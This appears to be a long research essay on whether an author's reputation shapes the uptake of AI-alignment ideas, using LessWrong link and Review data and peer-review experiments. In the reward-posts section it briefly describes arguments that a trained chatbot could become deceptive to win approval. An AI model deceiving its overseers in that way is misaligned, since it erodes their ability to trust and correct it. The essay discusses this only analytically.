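The logit lens and the Waluigi effect differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much an author's name matters. The effect of reputation is easier to judge when a well-known author and an obscure one publish nearly the same idea. If only one version gains acceptance, the idea alone can't explain why. Reputation might, but so might any other difference between the versions.

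Two sets of texts are similar enough for this comparison. Between 2019 and 2022, four authors described language models as a source of many agents, or at least as something other than a single agent. In 2022, two authors argued that training a system with rewards doesn't by itself make it want rewards.

### Language models as a source of many agents

Gurkenglas posted the 118-word *Implications of GPT-2* to LessWrong in 2019. Gurkenglas suggested letting a future version of GPT-2 write one side of a Turing test transcript while a human judge writes the other. If the model passed, people could use it to imitate a hierarchy of AI safety researchers, each delegating parts of a problem to others. Gurkenglas called this a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", meaning systems that always pick the action that best serves a fixed goal.

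The post doesn't say what sort of thing the model is. Much of the comment thread was about whether GPT-2 could sort a list of four numbers, but some comments come closer to describing the model. One commenter worried that a model might produce outputs that cause people to run it again under easier conditions. Someone, apparently Gurkenglas, replied that the model's predictions in training don't affect which text it sees next, so training wouldn't encourage this. Janus made much the same argument three years later. Another reply said that a model should learn to judge how intelligent a writer is, because that helps predict the writer's next words.

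David Chalmers, a New York University philosopher famous for his work on consciousness, made his remark in 2020 in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a group post on the philosophy site Daily Nous. The post collected short pieces by Askell, Chalmers and others, which the editor, Annette Zimmermann, introduced as brief thoughts and not worked-out positions. Chalmers mostly discussed intelligence, consciousness and understanding, and spent five sentences on agency. He wrote that GPT-3 doesn't look much like an agent and is more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them. He added that perhaps we should assess those systems, and not GPT-3, for agency and consciousness. This is close to janus's distinction between simulator and simulacrum, though Chalmers didn't use those terms.

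Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, published *Language Models as Agent Models* in December 2022, three months after "Simulators". He was answering people who doubted that a model trained only on text could learn anything about what writers mean, since it never observes their beliefs or aims. He argued that good prediction often requires guessing what sort of person wrote the text. If a document has just claimed that rutabagas are sentient, the best prediction of the next sentence depends on what else someone with that belief would think.

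Andreas claimed that models sometimes form rough representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write. He illustrated both claims with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and doesn't state the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

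That is probably about as accurate as any classifier could be. Suppose that each statement is one token, and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything takes each statement from either set with probability 1/2, so the first five all come from the same set with probability

2 · (1/2)⁵ = 1/16.

In these articles, the best guess, that the author believes only that set, is wrong. Authors of this type write a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or about 98%. The network had evidently learned almost everything about an author that can be inferred from the text.

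Andreas could also control what the network wrote. When he set its starting state to the average for one of the narrower types, 89% of the articles it wrote kept to that type's beliefs. He concluded that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with its own beliefs, but that people can easily make it act like one of the authors.

He also collected evidence from more realistic models. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units nevertheless tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

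All four authors separate the model from the people or agents it can imitate, though Gurkenglas only implies the separation, but they wrote for different readers. Gurkenglas used forum terms without explaining them, and Chalmers used everyday images for a general philosophical audience. In a long essay for alignment researchers, Janus invented a vocabulary, included simulacra that aren't agents, and speculated about superintelligence. Andreas wrote for language processing researchers, took the terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" from philosophy, and discussed only agents. Andreas also reported experiments, including cases where the models failed.

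### Which versions spread

Readers did little more than quote the two short versions. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, quoted the chameleon passage. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, noted a different line by Chalmers about the limits of language models and thought GPT-3's own replies were the best part of the group post. Janus quoted the chameleon passage two years later and called it lucid.

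Chalmers's fame probably helped his remark survive that long, since few people would remember five sentences by an unknown philosopher in a group post. But his fame did not lead others to develop the remark, which he had not offered as a theory.

The group post also allows a comparison between pieces with the same date, venue and audience. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in the next piece that GPT-3 has no coherent identity across contexts, because many different agents produced its training text. GPT-3 praises science when the prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, and disparages it when the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Askell's paragraph explains more than Chalmers's, since it gives a cause and an example that people with access to the model could try. Still, janus quoted Chalmers. He was better known, but his chameleon is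 also easier to remember than Sarah and Bob, so even here we can't tell whether the name or the wording made the difference.

Askell soon used this property of language models in the 2021 experiment with fourteen sample conversations, on which she was first author and which Marks and colleagues cite. Someone can use an idea successfully without anyone citing the paragraph where they first described it.

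Gurkenglas's post got little recognition until janus reprinted it in full, describing it as the earliest discussion they knew of what would happen if this kind of prediction "actually works". By then GPT-3 had made the question much less hypothetical. In 2019, readers had to imagine a far better model for the proposal to make sense, and the commenters were understandably unsure that such a model was coming.

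The two full versions did much better. Raemon's *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* (2023) and its accompanying spreadsheet list 128 pingbacks for "Simulators" by December 2023, all but five of them from other authors. Among posts written in 2022, only Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI catastrophe had more. Outside the forum, the Nature paper on role-play cited janus. Andreas's paper reached researchers who build agents out of language models, and *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a large survey of that work, cites it. Marks and colleagues cite Andreas, an MIT researcher, and the pseudonymous janus side by side for the idea that models learn personas.

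These counts can't show whether janus or Andreas had more influence. Pingbacks leave out Andreas's main audience, and a count of academic citations would have the opposite bias, because many academics prefer to cite papers. The broad pattern is still clear:

| | Pen name | Established academic |
|---|---|---|
| **Short remark, 2019–2020** | Gurkenglas: janus reprinted the post | Chalmers: janus and Princeton CITP quoted the remark |
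| **Full treatment, late 2022** | Janus: 128 pingbacks in 15 months, later academic citations | Andreas: academic citations, later credit from Anthropic researchers |

In the table, how far an idea spread differs much more between short remarks and long essays than between famous and pseudonymous authors, since a long essay published under a pen name spread and a famous author's short remark didn't. This doesn't show that reputation has no effect, particularly since janus had contacts that Gurkenglas may have lacked.

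### Two posts about reward

Turner posted *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2022. Sam Ringer, who apparently had no record on the forum comparable to Turner's, posted *Models Don't "Get Reward"* on 30 December. Ringer opened by saying the post basically rewrote part of Turner's in language Ringer found clearer.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the training algorithm uses the reward, and the model never receives anything. Ringer therefore objected to a common argument that chatbots will become deceptive in order to get more reward, because people sometimes approve of answers that deceive them. That argument treats the model like a dog that learns to sit because it wants biscuits. Ringer thought training was more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing those that don't, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command even though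 no dog ever got a biscuit.

Both authors thought the word "reward" was partly causing the confusion. Turner tried replacing it with "cognition-updater", and Ringer asked readers to restate arguments about AI without it. Both also admitted making the mistake themselves, even though Turner has a doctorate.

Turner's post is more than twice as long as Ringer's. It answers several objections, discusses wireheading, and compares reward to a chisel, a comparison Ringer left out. Ringer added an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent still ran to the right. Rewarding agents for reaching the coin had also selected for agents that always ran right.

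Ringer then rewrote the argument about deception. Training can reinforce deceptive answers directly because people approve of them, or it can produce a model with a goal of its own that deception happens to serve. Both explanations still allow for deception, but neither assumes that reward was the model's goal from the start.

The posts agree less about what should replace the old picture. Ringer wanted people to see reinforcement learning mainly as selection. Turner thought this view skips over how rewards change a network, and recommended the view mostly for thinking of ways that training could go wrong. Ringer also stated that a learned goal obviously won't be to get more reward, because the model doesn't see the reward. But a model could learn from its training text that a scoring program exists and aim for a high score without ever observing one. Turner had left this possibility open,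 so Ringer's simpler version left out a qualification, much as Alexander's version of "Simulators" did.

Voters liked the two posts about equally, with 353 points for Ringer's and 378 for Turner's. The links are far less equal. The list under Ringer's post, which runs to November 2025, has 26 links, of which 11 come from posts and 15 from comments. The list under Turner's runs to July 2026 and has about 245, roughly half of them from posts. Of the 26 posts and comments that link to Ringer, 15 also link to Turner. One of the 15 is a section of *Scheming AIs*, a long report that also circulated outside the forum. Turner's title also became a stock phrase. Four later posts in his list have titles that repeat, reverse or question it, including *When is reward ever the optimization target?*

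Turner's own later writing accounts for some of the gap. In Raemon's count, 17 of the 63 pingbacks to Turner's post came from Turner. Removing the same share from the later total would leave nearly 180 links, still about seven times as many as Ringer's. Turner also published first, and Ringer referred readers to Turner's post in the opening lines, so anyone disputing the claim would naturally address the original. These factors could produce a large gap even if reputation had no effect.

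Ringer's high karma suggests that readers were willing to consider a post from a lesser-known author. But Turner's reputation helped Ringer somewhat, because readers who trusted Turner had a reason to trust a restatement of his argument. Readers also wanted plainer language. Turner later regretted overusing in-group terminology, which he thought had limited his post's impact.

Turner's post partly restated an earlier one, "Utility ≠ Reward". He credits that post with the point that reward can shape an agent without becoming the agent's aim, and says his own essay goes further. One reviewer had read the earlier work on inner alignment and could repeat its terms, but understood the problem only after reading Turner. As with Gurkenglas and janus, the later and fuller treatment became the standard reference. Ringer's version came later still and was clearer, but it was shorter and didn't replace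 Turner's.

### What the comparisons can't separate

In the four texts about language models, the two early ones are short and the two late ones are full treatments. A simple model shows why this is a problem. Let a be the uptake of a short, early text by an author with little reputation. Suppose that an established reputation adds r, a full treatment adds d, and publication in late 2022 adds t. The expected uptake is then

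- Gurkenglas: a
- Chalmers: a + r
- Janus: a + d + t
- Andreas: a + r + d + t

The difference between janus and Gurkenglas, like the difference between Andreas and Chalmers, is d + t, the combined effect of developing the idea further and publishing it later. No combination of these comparisons separates the two effects, so we can't tell whether "Simulators" succeeded because janus worked the idea out or because readers had seen GPT-3 by then. ChatGPT came out less than three months after the essay and made the subject much more popular, which would have helped a good essay by almost anyone.

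Estimating the model's r by subtracting the uptake of Gurkenglas's text from that of Chalmers's, or janus's from Andreas's, would require a measure of uptake that works for forum posts, philosophy blogs and research papers. It would also require the texts in each pair to differ only in their authors' reputation. Janus had help that Andreas didn't, including Alexander's explainer *janus simulators* on Astral Codex Ten. Ignoring that help makes the effect of reputation look smaller than it is.

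Earlier versions also influenced later ones. Janus had read both Gurkenglas and Chalmers, and could combine their points with two years of experience using GPT-3. Ringer had Turner's post to improve on. A later author can keep what worked in an earlier version and drop what confused people, so a later success may partly reflect the earlier author's work.

The selection problem applies here too, since the comparison includes Gurkenglas's post only because janus happened to know it. Other people may well have had the same thought about GPT-2 in 2019 and written it in a comment or a post that got few votes. If so, unknown authors with this idea fared worse than the table suggests. Established academics did too if some of them made a similar remark in a lecture that nobody quoted.

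## What votes, links and annual reviews show

LessWrong's records cover everyone who posted in a given year, including authors whose posts have been forgotten. The most useful year is 2022, because "Simulators", Turner's post on reward and the main shard theory post all came out between July and September. They competed for the same readers and in the same Annual Review.

### Links, karma and places in the 2022 Review

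The first three columns of numbers below come from the spreadsheet behind Raemon's December 2023 ranking. Karma has changed a little since then. The preliminary places come from RobertM's *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023), which lists the first twenty posts. The final places come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which numbers its list from zero, so the post numbered 14 came 15th.

| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | From other authors | Preliminary place | Final place |
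|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin" (Yudkowsky) | 870 | 159 | 157 | 1 | 1 |
| "Simulators" (janus) | 612 | 128 | 123 | 3 | 15 |
| The "sharp left turn" post (Soares) | 273 | 97 | 90 | Below 20 | 43 |
| "Reward is not the optimization target" (Turner) | 341 | 63 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| "How likely is deceptive alignment?" (Hubinger) | 101 | 48 | 35 | Below 20 | Not listed |
| "The shard theory of human values" (Pope and Turner) | 238 | 43 | 43 | 15 | 49 |
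| "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (Christiano) | 862 | 28 | 28 | 4 | 3 |

"Simulators", an essay by a pseudonymous author, ranks second by links, and almost none of those links are self-citations. Self-citation matters a good deal elsewhere in the ranking. "Notes on Resolve", with 9 karma, is the 21st most-linked post of the year, and all 28 of its links come from its own author. The shard theory post has no links from Pope, but the spreadsheet lists only one author per post, so links from his co-author, Turner, presumably count as coming from someone else.

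The spreadsheet also adds up the karma of the linking posts. On that measure "Simulators" drops to fourth with 7,723 points, just behind Soares's post with 7,728. Posts linking to "Simulators" average 60 karma, the lowest figure among the twenty most-linked posts, while those linking to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" average 110. Some of the people who linked to janus's post were probably new authors themselves, and others may have been writing on technical subjects that few people vote on.

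Links and endorsements differ partly because a link can't be negative. Suppose ten people write posts that link to an essay, five because they find it important and five because they think it misleads people. The essay gains ten pingbacks, but in the Review, where +4 means "important", the first five might each vote +4 and the others −4, for a total of zero. "Simulators" attracted this kind of disagreement, including a critical review from Habryka. The essay also supplied terms, and an author who uses the word "simulacrum" will often link to the essay to avoid having to explain the word.

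Voters are also a different group from the authors who link to posts. Pingbacks to an alignment post come mostly from people writing about alignment, while anyone eligible can vote in the Review, including readers who mainly come for other subjects. An essay about facing unpleasant facts came 8th in 2022, and one about medical luck came 12th. Hubinger's post on deceptive alignment, the eighth most-linked of the year, isn't among the 161 posts with a positive score. Specialists evidently needed it, but it had only 101 karma, and few other people seem to have read it.

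A post can also do well in the vote with fewer links. Ringer's "Models Don't 'Get Reward'" is not among the hundred or so most-linked posts, but it finished 39th, ten places above the shard theory post. People who found it clarifying could vote for it even if they never had a reason to cite it.

Both broad framings fell in the rankings between the two votes. "Simulators" fell twelve places, while no other post in the preliminary top ten fell more than eight. The shard theory post fell 34, more than any other post in the top twenty. Some voters surely reconsidered after reading the reviews, but the way rankings work could also explain part of these drops. Posts that start near the top have more room to fall than to rise, and scores are closer together further down the list, so a small change in score can move a post many places. The four posts that started just below shard theory fell between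 14 and 30 places.

Turner's post on reward stayed 5th. He also co-wrote the shard theory post, which finished 44 places lower, so his name can't easily explain the difference, although Pope is listed first on the joint post. The post on reward makes one fairly definite claim, while the shard theory post sketches a whole theory of how values form, which even friendly readers thought had a large gap. Soares's reply to Turner's diamond proposal finished 117th, below both posts, although he ran MIRI at the time.

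### How much the voters' own standing counts

Most posts never came near a final vote:

| Stage of the 2022 Review | Posts | Share of the year's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 5,330 | 100% |
| At least one preliminary vote | 579 | 10.9% |
| At least two preliminary votes | 363 | 6.8% |
| At least one review, so in the final vote | 168 | 3.2% |

Between the last two stages, 195 posts dropped out because nobody reviewed them. An author with friends on the site can ask one of them to write a short review. Authors may also review their own work, as janus did, though a newcomer might not know this or might feel awkward doing it.

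A fairly small group dominated the final vote. Of 333 voters, 121 had at least 1,000 karma, and they cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. In those years the organisers gave such users triple weight, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. If we ignore differences in the strength of individual votes, these 121 people, about a third of the voters, had

3 × 2,801 / (3 × 2,801 + 2,206) ≈ 79%

of the influence. The 24 voters with at least 10,000 karma had about 23% between them. A newcomer's post could therefore be popular with other newcomers and still do badly.

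For the 2023 round, the organisers replaced this rule and weighted each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. They disliked the sudden jump at 1,000 karma, and called karma "a pretty messy indicator" of judgment. Most long-standing users' votes now count eight or nine times as much as a beginner's, and a few users' votes count fourteen times as much. The new rule distinguishes more finely between experienced users, but it hasn't given newcomers a larger say.

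Most people also vote on very few posts. In the 2023 round, 247 of 408 voters cast fewer than the six votes the organisers had asked for, as did 228 of 363 in the 2024 round. Someone who votes on three or four posts will probably choose ones they already remember, which helps posts that were widely read when they came out. This may be one reason karma and Review votes partly match. After the first Review, a user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its review votes, where 1 would be a perfect match. Leaving out one post raised it to 0.425. According to that user, voters had marked this post down heavily because of who wrote it, even though the organisers had removed authors' names from the voting page for that round.

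### Who wrote the twenty most-linked posts

The spreadsheet gives usernames but not account ages, which would be a poor guide anyway because a well-known researcher may open an account late. Here, an author counts as established if people in the field knew their alignment research before the post came out. The remaining authors are classified by whether they used a pen name and whether they had a known co-author, employer or training programme behind them.

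By this rule established authors wrote 15 of the 20 posts. Yudkowsky, Soares, Hubinger, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes wrote two each, and Turner, Ajeya Cotra, Neel Nanda, LawrenceC and Holden Karnofsky wrote one each. The other five are:

| Post | Links from others | Pen name? | Known connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Simulators" (janus) | 123 | Yes | Conjecture |
| "The shard theory of human values" (Pope) | 43 | No | Turner as co-author |
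| "Mysteries of mode collapse" (janus) | 30 | Yes | Conjecture |
| "Externalized reasoning oversight" (tamera) | 29 | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Shard Theory: An Overview" (David Udell) | 28 | No | Team Shard |

The five posts are a quarter of the twenty and received about a quarter of the links from other authors (253 of 993). Almost half of those went to "Simulators". Without it, the other four have 15% of the links.

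Several of these decisions are debatable. Janus had two years of experience with GPT-3, and "Mysteries of mode collapse" came out two months after "Simulators", when janus was no longer unknown. The shard theory post would count as the work of an established author if Turner's name came first. The count treats tamera as a newcomer only because no earlier alignment research under that name seems to be well known. A stricter count could reduce the five posts to two or three. The role of contacts is less doubtful, since at least four of the five posts came from someone with a visible connection to a company, a known researcher or a mentoring group. Authors with neither a record nor a contact are very rare in this list, and there may be none.

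Leaving out authors' links to their own posts changes little. Karnofsky's post and both of Byrnes's drop out of the top twenty. Most of the links to Byrnes's posts came from later parts of his own series. The replacements are posts by Christiano, Nanda and Adam Shimi, who were all established authors.

The established authors' posts also did better in the Review. Ten of the fifteen finished in the top fifty, compared with two of the other five ("Simulators" and "The shard theory of human values"). But the sample is so small that chance could explain the gap. If those twelve places were assigned at random among the twenty posts, the group of five would get two or fewer about 30% of the time.

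Pen names alone don't seem to have been much of an obstacle. Besides janus, four writers using pen names had AI posts in the final top thirty. Gwern's short story about an AI takeover came 7th, Veedrac's post on optimisation 23rd, nostalgebraist's analysis of a DeepMind scaling result 24th, and lc's post on slowing AI development 29th. Gwern and nostalgebraist already had reputations under their pen names after years of building a readership.

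### The next two Reviews

Of 6,264 posts written in 2023, 662 were nominated and 209 advanced with a review and a positive vote total. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks several of the posts whose histories appear above, and not all of them did well.

Rumbelow and Watkins's report on glitch tokens came 19th, one place behind the activation steering post by Turner and colleagues. By the rule used for 2022, the glitch token report was the only AI post in the top twenty from authors who weren't established. A later post by Watkins on another strange token, " petertodd", came only 161st. Pope's objections to the Yudkowsky interview came 87th despite their high karma, and his post on evolution came 127th.

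Nardo's post on the Waluigi effect isn't among the 214 on the list, though it has more karma than most of them. It probably dropped out earlier, because it got too few preliminary votes or no reviews. A year and a half after the term was in wide use, hardly anyone seems to have wanted to argue that the post deserved a lasting place. The contrast with the glitch tokens fits the pattern of the case histories, in which ideas that readers could check for themselves kept their value better. But this is only one pair of posts, and many popular posts must disappear from the Review simply because people forget them.

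Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom readers already knew and who had written several long reports on AI risk, took first place and six of the top fifty places in the 2024 Review (*Voting Results for the 2024 Review*). The ranking alone doesn't show whether this reflects loyal readers or six very good essays.

### Why a list of winners gives no success rate

Nobody seems to have sorted all 5,330 posts from 2022 by whether their author was new, so the newcomers' success rate is unknown. Even a known rate would be hard to interpret. For example, if newcomers had written 3,000 of that year's posts and 10 of the top 100, a newcomer's post would have been about a twelfth as likely as anyone else's to reach the top 100.

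That sounds like strong evidence of prejudice, but the gap mixes several things together. Newcomers may write about less popular subjects, and many first posts are simply not very good. Suppose further that all of the top 100 posts are about alignment, and that readers who couldn't see the names would have rated every one of them highly. The comparison might then change like this:

| Posts compared (invented figures) | Newcomers in the top 100 | Others in the top 100 | Newcomers' rate relative to others' |
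|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10 of 3,000 (0.33%) | 90 of 2,330 (3.9%) | About a twelfth |
| Alignment posts | 10 of 600 (1.7%) | 90 of 1,500 (6%) | Just over a quarter |
| Alignment posts rated highly without names | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | Two thirds |

In this example, subject and quality explain most of the gap, and reputation could explain at most the remaining third. With different invented numbers, reputation could explain nearly all of it. The real figures for the bottom row don't exist, because nobody has had a year of posts rated by readers who didn't know who wrote them.

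Even with those figures, the last row would understate the effect of reputation, because it compares only posts of equal quality. A stranger as clever as janus, but without janus's draft readers, might have published a worse essay than "Simulators", and the comparison would leave out that disadvantage.

### Is there a regression?

Forum users often say that better-known authors get more upvotes. They are probably right, but those authors may also write better posts. The usual way to separate such influences is a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. No one appears to have published a regression of LessWrong karma on an author's standing.

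The closest evidence is an analysis of the EA Forum by Matt Brooks, Alejandro Botas and Rob Gordon. They had a language model grade every fourth post since the start of 2024 from 1 to 10 on qualities such as reasoning and use of evidence. It also graded the author's fame, based on the model's prior knowledge and how often the author had posted recently. Fame was slightly more closely related to the quality grades than to measures of attention-seeking, such as how clickable the title was. The researchers call this "perhaps reassuring".

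The correlation between fame and quality is mildly reassuring at best. The same kind of model graded both, so a bias toward famous authors could produce the correlation by itself. The researchers acknowledge that a post's text can reveal things about its author. Good writers also tend to become well known, which would create the same correlation whether or not the forum is biased. The analysis doesn't estimate how much more karma a famous author gets for a post of the same quality. The researchers have offered to share their data, which might allow a first attempt.

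*I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* reports a regression on 189 posts from 2025 that their authors published on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Of these, 134 were about AI safety. The model predicts a post's LessWrong karma by multiplying its EA Forum karma by a number that depends on the topic. It has no term for the author.

Adding one could make this a useful test of reputation, because the text is the same on both sites while the author may be well known on only one of them. Let L and E be the post's karma on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and let k_L and k_E be the karma that the author had on each site beforehand. The model would be

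ln(L/E) = a + b · ln(k_L/k_E),

with a separate value of a for each topic. If b were zero, being better known on one site would bring no advantage there. If b were 0.1, an author with 10,000 karma on LessWrong and 100 on the EA Forum would get about 1.6 times as much karma on LessWrong, relative to the EA Forum, as an author equally well known on both.

The estimate would still be too high if authors earn more karma on the forum whose readers like their style. Someone whose dry technical posts have always done better on LessWrong than on the EA Forum will have more karma on LessWrong, and their next such post will do better there too, even if nobody looks at the name.

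## Experiments that change or hide the author's name

Experiments can separate the effect of an author's name from the effect of their style by giving readers the same text and randomly choosing which of them see the name. Most of these experiments come from academic peer review, in which editors ask researchers to judge a manuscript before publication. Reviewers know who wrote the manuscript in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

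### One manuscript under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper that two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so reviewers couldn't favor one for his employer, and nobody had posted a draft online for reviewers to find.

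The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Depending on the group, they saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name, and never both. In the main comparison the invitation named nobody, and the name appeared only on the manuscript, after the reviewer had agreed to read it. These groups returned 313 reports:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
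|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Inoua's name raised the rejection rate by 17 percentage points compared with no name, and Smith's lowered it by 26. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave more favorable answers to narrower questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. The reviewers wrote anonymously and had nothing to gain from flattering him. Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed that a prominent researcher's paper was good. Reviewers with many citations of their own were no less affected.

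The experiment's main limit is that it used only one manuscript. *What's in a name?* (Palan, 2023), a talk by the team member who edited the journal, describes the manuscript as 54 pages long and "a little unorthodox", which made it unlikely that everyone would love it or that everyone would hate it. Names probably matter most for papers like this. "Simulators" was also long and unorthodox, so the experiment is more comparable to alignment essays than its subject suggests. Palan adds that reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, that the team didn't observe editors' decisions, and that Smith and Inoua differ in ethnicity as well as fame. Some of the gap may therefore reflect something other than reputation.

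*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which Okike and colleagues sent an invented surgical study to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. The study listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers who replied, those who could see the names judged the study more favourably than those who could not.

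Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using false names and made-up institutions of low prestige. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Peters and Ceci resubmitted no papers under the original names for comparison, and reviewers often disagree. When a machine-learning conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that only 38–64% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. If nine papers each had a 62% chance of rejection, the highest in that range, eight or more would be rejected about 9% of the time without any prejudice.

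### Five hundred papers at one conference

Tomkins and colleagues were helping to run WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, and had to advise on whether it should start hiding authors' names. They randomly split the reviewers into a group that saw names and a group that didn't, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They defined a famous author as one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 papers overall.

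To allow for quality, they took the scores from the two reviewers who couldn't see the names and used these to predict whether a reviewer who could see them would recommend acceptance. Leaving out the factors that made no clear difference, their model is

ln(odds of a positive score) = −1.83 + 0.80q + 0.49f + 0.46u + 0.74c.

Here q is the blind reviewers' quality score in standard deviations, and f, u and c are 1 if the paper has a famous author, an author at a top university or an author at a top company, respectively, and 0 otherwise. A famous author therefore multiplies the odds of a positive score by e^0.49, or 1.63. This would raise a 25% chance of a positive score to 35%, and an author at a top company would raise it to 41%. An author's gender made no statistically significant difference.

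The quality score is noisy, though. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If their errors are independent, only about 55% of the variation in the average of two such scores reflects real differences in quality. If famous authors do write better papers, the score would miss part of their advantage, and that part would appear in the model as an effect of fame. By a rough calculation, famous authors' papers would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation better for this to explain the whole effect. That is a large difference, but not an absurd one for people who have published a hundred papers. *The role of author identities in peer review*, a 2023 paper, notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

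Huber's experiment doesn't have this problem, since every group received the same manuscript. The two studies support each other because Huber's holds quality fixed and the other, which can only estimate quality, covers 500 papers instead of one.

### Names and the decision to read

On a forum, nobody assigns posts to reviewers, so the author's name can affect whether people read a post at all. Both experiments also measured something similar. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who answered agreed to review, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two rates is small enough to be due to chance.

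An unknown name may therefore do little harm by itself at this stage, while a famous one attracts extra readers. But each researcher in this experiment had only one invitation to consider. On a forum's front page, readers drawn to a famous author's post have less time for the others.

At WSDM, reviewers first "bid" for the papers they wanted to read. Those who saw authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, and those who did not bid for 24.9. Seeing names also shifted bids modestly towards papers from top universities and companies, multiplying the odds of a bid by 1.13 and 1.17 respectively. Famous authors had no clear effect on bids.

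Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua, an unknown author, judged the paper less harshly than reviewers who learned his name only from the manuscript. This offset part of the penalty, and the remaining difference from fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. The people who vote on a newcomer's post have likewise seen the name and opened the post anyway. They may judge it fairly, and the newcomer's disadvantage may be mostly that few people open it.

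### Hidden names in an open technical community

The study whose setting most resembles an alignment forum is about the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft to a public website, and anyone can comment on it through mailing lists, which helps authors revise their work. In the early 2000s about 80 new or revised drafts arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, so participants had to choose what to read. A draft that interests nobody is rarely officially rejected and usually expires after six months. Participants gain standing largely through their past contributions to the IETF.

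All of this is more like LessWrong than like a journal, but the IETF has no karma and an editorial board makes the final decision to publish. Engineers can also often find out whether a protocol works by building it, which isn't possible with a framing.

Between 2000 and 2003, clerks who were short of time before IETF meetings sometimes replaced some of the authors' names with "et al." in the emails announcing new drafts. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) treats this as an accidental experiment. It counts authors as high-status if they had chaired an IETF working group, a position similar to a journal editor's. Every draft still listed all the names on its front page, so "et al." hid a chair's name only from people who didn't click through to the draft.

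Drafts from the rush before a meeting might do badly for other reasons, such as being less polished. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore compared the drop in publication when "et al." hid a chair with the drop when it hid other authors. Their simplest model, for drafts that individuals submitted on their own initiative, implies roughly these publication rates:

| | Names in the email | "Et al." in the email |
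|---|---|---|
| No chair among the authors | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| A chair among the authors | 15.5% | 3.9% if it hid the chair |

Having a chair as an author added 10 percentage points when the names were visible and 3.4 when the chair's name was hidden, so about two thirds of the advantage depended on readers seeing the name in an email. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the version published in 2011, puts the share at up to three quarters.

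The effect is large for such a small change, but it depends on few cases. "Et al." hid a chair on only about 127 of the 3,719 individual drafts. The table implies that about five of these were published, when about 13 would have been if the chair's name made no difference, so the conclusion depends on roughly eight drafts. Simcoe and Waguespack got a similar result when they measured status by the number of documents an author had already published at the IETF. When they included both measures, hiding a chair no longer mattered but hiding a long publication record did, so readers may have been responding more to an author's track record than to the position of chair.

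They also looked at 1,326 drafts, most of which working groups had asked for, and 47% of which were published. Hiding names made no difference to these, presumably because people who were already waiting for a draft read it whoever wrote it. For the other drafts, hiding a chair's name reduced the number of mailing lists that discussed them. The number of replies seemed to fall too, though this could have been chance. A chair's name seems to have helped mainly by getting people to look at the draft.

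If the forums work similarly, a newcomer would do best to answer a question that established researchers have already asked in public. Someone who offers a framing nobody requested, as janus and Pope did, is in the same position as an engineer who submits an individual draft.

### The effect of one early vote

A famous name can also bring early votes from people who follow the author. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured the effect of early votes on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Randomizing let them separate the effect of a high score on later votes from the effect of the comment's quality.

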